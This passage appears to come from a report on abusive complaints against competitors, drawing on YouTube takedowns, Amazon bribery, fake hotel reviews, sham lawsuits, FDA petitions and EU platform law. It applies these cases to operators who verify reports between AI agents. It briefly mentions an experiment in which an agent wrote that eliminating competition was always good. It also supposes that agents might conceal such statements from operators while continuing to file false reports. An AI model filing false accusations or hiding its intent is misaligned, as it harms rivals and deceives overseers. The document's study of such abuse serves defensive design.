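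### Abuse that YouTube's reviewers catch

YouTube's published figures on copyright removal requests separate suspected lies from mistakes. Anyone can ask for a video to be removed through a public web form, and a team handles these requests. YouTube calls a request abusive if the team thinks the sender probably lied about owning the copyright, and invalid if the sender misunderstood the law or left out necessary information.

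In the second half of 2023, the team judged 6.17% of requests through the form abusive and 6.48% invalid, and it removed the video in 86.30% of cases. For 2025, YouTube again reported that more than 6% of requests were abusive. The share in an earlier report was 8.6%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. It may have fallen because fewer people lie, because more honest people use the form, or because the reviewers miss more lies.

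YouTube's list of common types of people who abuse removal requests includes competitors, such as a creator who tries to remove a video aimed at the same audience. It also includes people who impersonate others, who want to hide criticism, or who pretend to have made a video first. YouTube doesn't say what share of abusive requests competitors send.

The published rate also leaves out abusive requests that reviewers accepted. The true rate in late 2023 was about 6.9% if reviewers caught 90% of abusive requests, and about 12.3% if they caught half, in which case the other half got a video removed. An operator could estimate how many abusive reports were accepted by having a stronger verifier recheck a random sample of accepted reports, as Ye and Steinhardt did with their ordinary judge's verdicts.

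Limiting who can report seems to reduce abuse. YouTube also offers some removal tools only to selected users, and the rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times as high on the public form as on those tools. But YouTube chooses who gets access, so the difference doesn't show that the tools make people more honest. In the headphone market, a similar restriction would keep out invented accounts and leave the reporting to established agents, which are more likely to be B's rivals.

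Selected users can still do a lot of damage by mistake. Some of them can give YouTube a reference file for Content ID, a system that automatically finds matching videos and makes claims against them. In one case, a news channel uploaded footage of a Mars rover that NASA had released for anyone to use. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

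### Bribes and sabotage at Amazon

On 18 September 2020, US prosecutors announced that a grand jury in Seattle had indicted six consultants who worked for independent sellers. Berg (2020), in *6 Indicted In $100M Amazon Marketplace Bribery Scheme*, reports that prosecutors accused them of conspiring to pay Amazon employees about $100,000 in bribes for advantages worth more than $100 million, including getting blocked sellers reinstated.

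The consultants also attacked their clients' competitors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two defendants admitted in plea agreements that they had conspired to pay bribes to "surveil and attack other merchants and product listings". The IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) quotes a prosecutor who accused the last two defendants of attacking competitors with fake reviews and posting obscene images on their pages.

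The consultants' clients received stolen information about how Amazon ranked reviews. The consultants also built up long histories of invented purchases on the false accounts they used for fake reviews, so that Amazon's software would treat them as real customers. Anyone who prepares early enough can therefore beat a scheme that gives extra weight to old accounts.

Another defendant, Rosenberg, paid for confidential notes on why Amazon had suspended certain clients, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*. Similar notes from a verifier of AI agents could help a lying agent learn why earlier reports had failed and write one that succeeds.

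The first defendant sentenced went to prison, the IRS reported, while Rosenberg received home detention and a fine. The court sentenced the last two US-based defendants in September 2023, three years after the indictment. A competitor that lost sales during an attack would have gained little from a conviction years later.

The $100 million covers all the advantages the consultants allegedly obtained, so it doesn't measure the harm to competitors. The case also doesn't show how common sabotage is, because a seller that just posts false complaints from its own computer leaves much less evidence than a bribery scheme, with its payments and messages.

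### Fake reviews of the hotel next door

Researchers can sometimes tell that some complaints are false without knowing which ones. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on the travel sites Expedia and TripAdvisor. Only customers could post reviews on Expedia, while anyone could on TripAdvisor, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

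A hotel might have worse reviews on TripAdvisor simply because the two sites attract different travellers. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore also compared hotels with different neighbours. They argued that fake reviews most benefit an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels, and least benefit a branded chain hotel whose owner has several. One reason is that an owner with many hotels risks the reputation of all of them if someone exposes the fakes.

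Suppose a hotel next to a small independent hotel has one or two stars in 12% of its TripAdvisor reviews and 8% of its Expedia reviews. For a similar hotel next to a large chain hotel, the shares are 9% and 7%. The gap between the sites is 4 percentage points for the first hotel and 2 for the second. Comparing the sites removes the effect of each hotel's real quality, and comparing the gaps removes the usual difference between the sites. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of having an independent neighbour rather than a chain.

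Mayzlin and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Hotels near neighbours with a strong incentive to fake reviews had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than hotels near neighbours with a weak incentive. The hotels with the strong incentive also had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor.

PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports an estimate that a hotel next to a small owner's independent hotel had about 5 more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. By the same estimates, the small owner's hotel had about 7 more fake positive reviews out of 120. Fake praise was thus somewhat more common than fake criticism. The balance could shift toward false accusations where AI agents can get rivals halted, because a successful accusation removes the rival altogether.

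These are average effects, so they don't prove that any particular owner wrote a fake review. They could also be wrong if real guests at hotels near small independents are harsher on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. In its reply, TripAdvisor mentioned the personalised service and value that travellers report, which might help explain the praise for a small hotel but not the extra complaints about the hotel next door.

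An operator could use the same method to look for false reports that its verifier missed. It could accept reports about some agents only from customers with a recorded purchase, and reports about others from anyone. If accepting reports from anyone increased complaints mainly against agents with close rivals, some of the extra complaints would probably be false. But rivals also look harder for real violations, so the operator would still need to investigate a sample of the complaints.

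### Lawsuits as a weapon

*Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, a 1985 article by economists William Baumol and Janusz Ordover, describes how firms misuse competition law. A firm that is losing customers to a more efficient rival can accuse that rival of competing unfairly. US law encourages antitrust suits by awarding a successful plaintiff three times its damages plus legal fees, while a defendant that wins usually pays its own lawyers.

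An accuser may profit from a suit even if it expects to lose the case. Suppose a suit costs each side $50,000 and has a 5% chance of winning $300,000. The accuser then loses $35,000 on average, ignoring any award of legal fees. But if the rival stops undercutting the accuser's prices to avoid another suit, and this brings the accuser an extra $5,000 a month, the accuser recovers that loss in seven months. Customers pay higher prices as a result, even though the court never finds a violation.

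Baumol and Ordover also give a reason to be suspicious of accusers who would benefit from the harm they allege. In the 1980s, Ford and Chrysler opposed a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota. If the venture had reduced competition and raised car prices, Ford and Chrysler would have benefited too. Their opposition suggested that they expected it to make their rivals stronger.

This reasoning applies to only some accusations between AI agents. If A complains that B and C have agreed to charge high prices for headphones, the operator might ask why A objects to an agreement that sends it customers. If A complains that B is deceiving people, the operator has no reason to ask this, because B's deception takes sales from A as well as harming customers.

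US courts are reluctant to punish accusers because people have a constitutional right to ask the government for help. A firm that sues a competitor is generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so unless the suit is a sham. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for shams. A court must first find that the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. It then considers whether the accuser meant to harm a competitor through the legal process itself rather than its outcome.

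In that case, Columbia had sued a hotel business that rented videodiscs to its guests, and lost. The Supreme Court still found that the suit was not a sham, because Columbia had reasonable grounds to bring it. The test therefore protects selfish accusers who have a plausible case. It also protects weak and exaggerated accusations if a reasonable person might have thought they could succeed.

Some appeals courts use a different test for a series of suits, asking whether the accuser filed them without regard to merit. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council* (1994), a court decided that unions' suits were not a sham because 15 of 29 had succeeded. EscRepVote would have been far harsher, since 15 accepted reports and 14 rejected ones would lower an agent's reputation from 0.67 to about 0.05. An operator can be stricter than a court because an agent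 has no constitutional right to file reports.

### Petitions that delay generic drugs

Drug companies can gain from a complaint simply because someone has to answer it. Anyone can file a citizen petition with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The maker of a brand-name drug can use one to ask the FDA to require more tests before approving a generic, a cheaper copy.

Suppose a drug earns its maker $1 million a day and a generic would take away 80% of that. A 30-day delay would be worth $24 million to the maker. If a petition costs $200,000, it is worth filing even with a 1% chance of causing such a delay.

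In *Citizen Petitions* (2016), Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied petitions of this kind filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of the petitions, and the FDA denied 92%. The companies filed 39% of petitions within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring, and the FDA denied 98% of those. These figures imply that the FDA denied about 88% of the rest, so late petitions were roughly one-sixth as likely to succeed as earlier ones.

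The timing suggests that some companies petitioned to gain time, but it doesn't prove it, because a company may also examine a generic more closely when it is about to reach the market. A denied petition may also contain nothing false, since the FDA may disagree about which tests are necessary or may already have dealt with the problem. The few successful petitions show that self-interested companies sometimes raise valid concerns, and a missed safety problem could harm many patients.

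Congress had already tried to stop petitions from causing delays. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can't postpone a generic drug's approval because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress later shortened the deadline for answering these petitions from 180 days to 150. In subsequent annual reports to Congress, the FDA attributed few delayed approvals to petitions, but it remained concerned that the law wasn't discouraging petitions intended mainly to cause delay. Those reports also can't fully account for the other work that scientists put off to answer petitions.

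According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the drug company ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to protect its antibiotic Vancocin from generics. In April 2012, the FDA rejected its petition and approved generic versions on the same day. The FTC sued in 2017, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the alleged misconduct had ended and was not about to resume. The court did not decide whether the petitions were a sham.

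A brand-name company can also delay a generic by suing over a patent. If it sues within 45 days of receiving notice of a challenge to its patent, the law generally bars final approval of the generic for up to 30 months, unless the case ends sooner. In 2020, an appeals court upheld a finding that one such suit over the testosterone gel AndroGel was a sham, but it cancelled an order to pay $448 million because the FTC lacked the power to seek that remedy in court. An accusation that automatically triggers a halt thus benefits the accuser even if a court later finds it baseless.

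### Giving the accused a reply

Takedown law lets the accused send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The service forwards the counter-notice to the accuser. If the accuser doesn't sue, the service can restore the material after 10 business days and should do so within 14.

The delay protects honest copyright owners, but it also guarantees some profit to someone who files a false complaint. In the headphone market, A would gain $140 and B would lose $420 over the ten business days (two weeks), even if B replied at once and A never answered. Urban and colleagues recommend abolishing the mandatory wait.

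Few people use counter-notices. Urban and Quilter found seven in their sample. Carpou cites a later study by Daniel Seng, which found 59 in 2011 and 82 in 2012, when they made up 0.02% of all notices. Search engines don't have to tell website owners about a notice, so some targets may not know that they need to reply. Targets who reply must give their name and address and accept the authority of a US court. One service told Urban and colleagues that users were too afraid to reply.

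Carpou points out that the low numbers could also mean that most notices are correct. YouTube's figures don't show whether that is true. Uploaders challenged 7.5% of the removals requested through the public form in late 2023. Across all its removal tools, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of counter-notices and rejected 75.8% because they were incomplete or didn't explain why the uploader had a right to the material. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices led to a lawsuit, but the other accusers weren't necessarily lying, since a lawsuit can cost far more than a video is worth.

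Content ID has a separate dispute process. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of its claims in the same period, and about two-thirds of those disputes succeeded because the claimant withdrew or didn't respond in time. People with a good case are more likely to dispute a claim, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to all claims.

An AI agent could answer a complaint within seconds and wouldn't be afraid of a court. If the operator also had complete logs, it could ask the accused agent, B, to respond before halting it, which would remove most of the accuser A's guaranteed profit. The operator would still need an exception for violations too dangerous to let continue, and A would have a reason to describe every alleged violation that way.

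### Making a knowing liar pay

Section 512(f) of the same US law makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. People who make honest mistakes are not liable under this rule, whereas a flat penalty for rejected reports would punish them along with liars. However, it is difficult to prove what the accuser knew.

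In an early successful case in 2004, a court held Diebold, a maker of voting machines, liable for sending notices to suppress leaked emails about faults in its machines. The court found that no reasonable copyright owner could have believed that the emails about these faults infringed its copyright. Later that year, in a case against the Motion Picture Association of America, an appeals court held that an accuser needs only a sincere belief that the material infringes. The association had not tried to download any films from the website it accused, but the site advertised "Full Length Downloadable Movies", and the court ruled in the association's favour.

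An accuser can therefore reduce its risk of liability by not investigating too closely. *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* partly addressed this problem by requiring copyright owners to consider fair use, an exception that permits some copying, before they send a notice. Universal had gotten YouTube to remove a home video of a child dancing to a Prince song, and the video stayed down for about six weeks. Even after this ruling, an accuser that sincerely considers fair use but reaches the wrong conclusion isn't liable.

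Competing sellers have gone to court over copyright takedown notices sent to Amazon. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* describes how GoPlus sent notices against washing machines sold by its competitor Ningbo Yituo. Amazon delisted the machines, and Ningbo Yituo sued, arguing that GoPlus's copyright was invalid. In another case, a man who said he had created a measuring cube sent Amazon notices against merchants that sold it and then sued them. The merchants counterclaimed under Section 512(f). The same blog's *512(f) Claim Sent to Trial (Which Didn't Happen)* (2025) reports that the judge refused to decide the counterclaim without a trial, and that the trial never took place.

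Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) criticizes the provision for having "no real teeth". In the headphone market, for example, A gains $50 from a successful lie that costs $1 to file, while B loses $150. If A has to repay only B's loss, the threat of a lawsuit deters A only if at least about a third of victims sue and win. Awarding legal fees as well would lower that share, but B would have to pay its lawyers first, and few businesses would do that to recover $150.

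An operator of AI agents may find intent easier to prove than a court does. One of Ye and Steinhardt's agents wrote that it was always good to eliminate competition, and courts rarely get such a direct statement. But if agents learn that operators punish such statements, they may stop writing them and keep making false reports.

### Suspending people who file unfounded notices

Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law, an online platform must warn anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. The rule is meant to stop repeat offenders without requiring their victims to sue. Most platforms have had to comply since February 2024, though the law exempts most small companies.

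The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the person's intention. It must also explain its policy in its terms of service. These rules leave more room for judgment than EscRepVote's escalating penalties, because a platform can excuse a few mistakes among thousands of accurate notices.

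However, according to the law's introduction, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if an ordinary person could tell without any substantive analysis. Musk's supposed claim to the words "Pharmacy Technician" might meet this standard, but a complaint that "fine in any weather" is a fraudulent description of headphones probably wouldn't. The rule therefore offers little protection against exaggerated complaints.

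Suspension also works only if the platform knows who is complaining. Divided evenly among the 65 accounts in Google's case, the 117,000 web addresses come to 1,800 per account, and a suspended sender could have opened another account. That case involved complaints against Google's search results, but Article 23 doesn't directly cover search engines, which the Act defines separately from online platforms.

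Platforms have to publish how many people they suspend under Article 23. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers several of its services, including Google Play, Google Shopping and YouTube. But a count of suspensions can't show whether the rule deters false complaints, since it could rise either because abuse has increased or because the platform has become better at catching it. A better test would be to track suspended accusers and check whether their complaints are more accurate after they return, and whether similar complaints against the same competitors arrive from new accounts.
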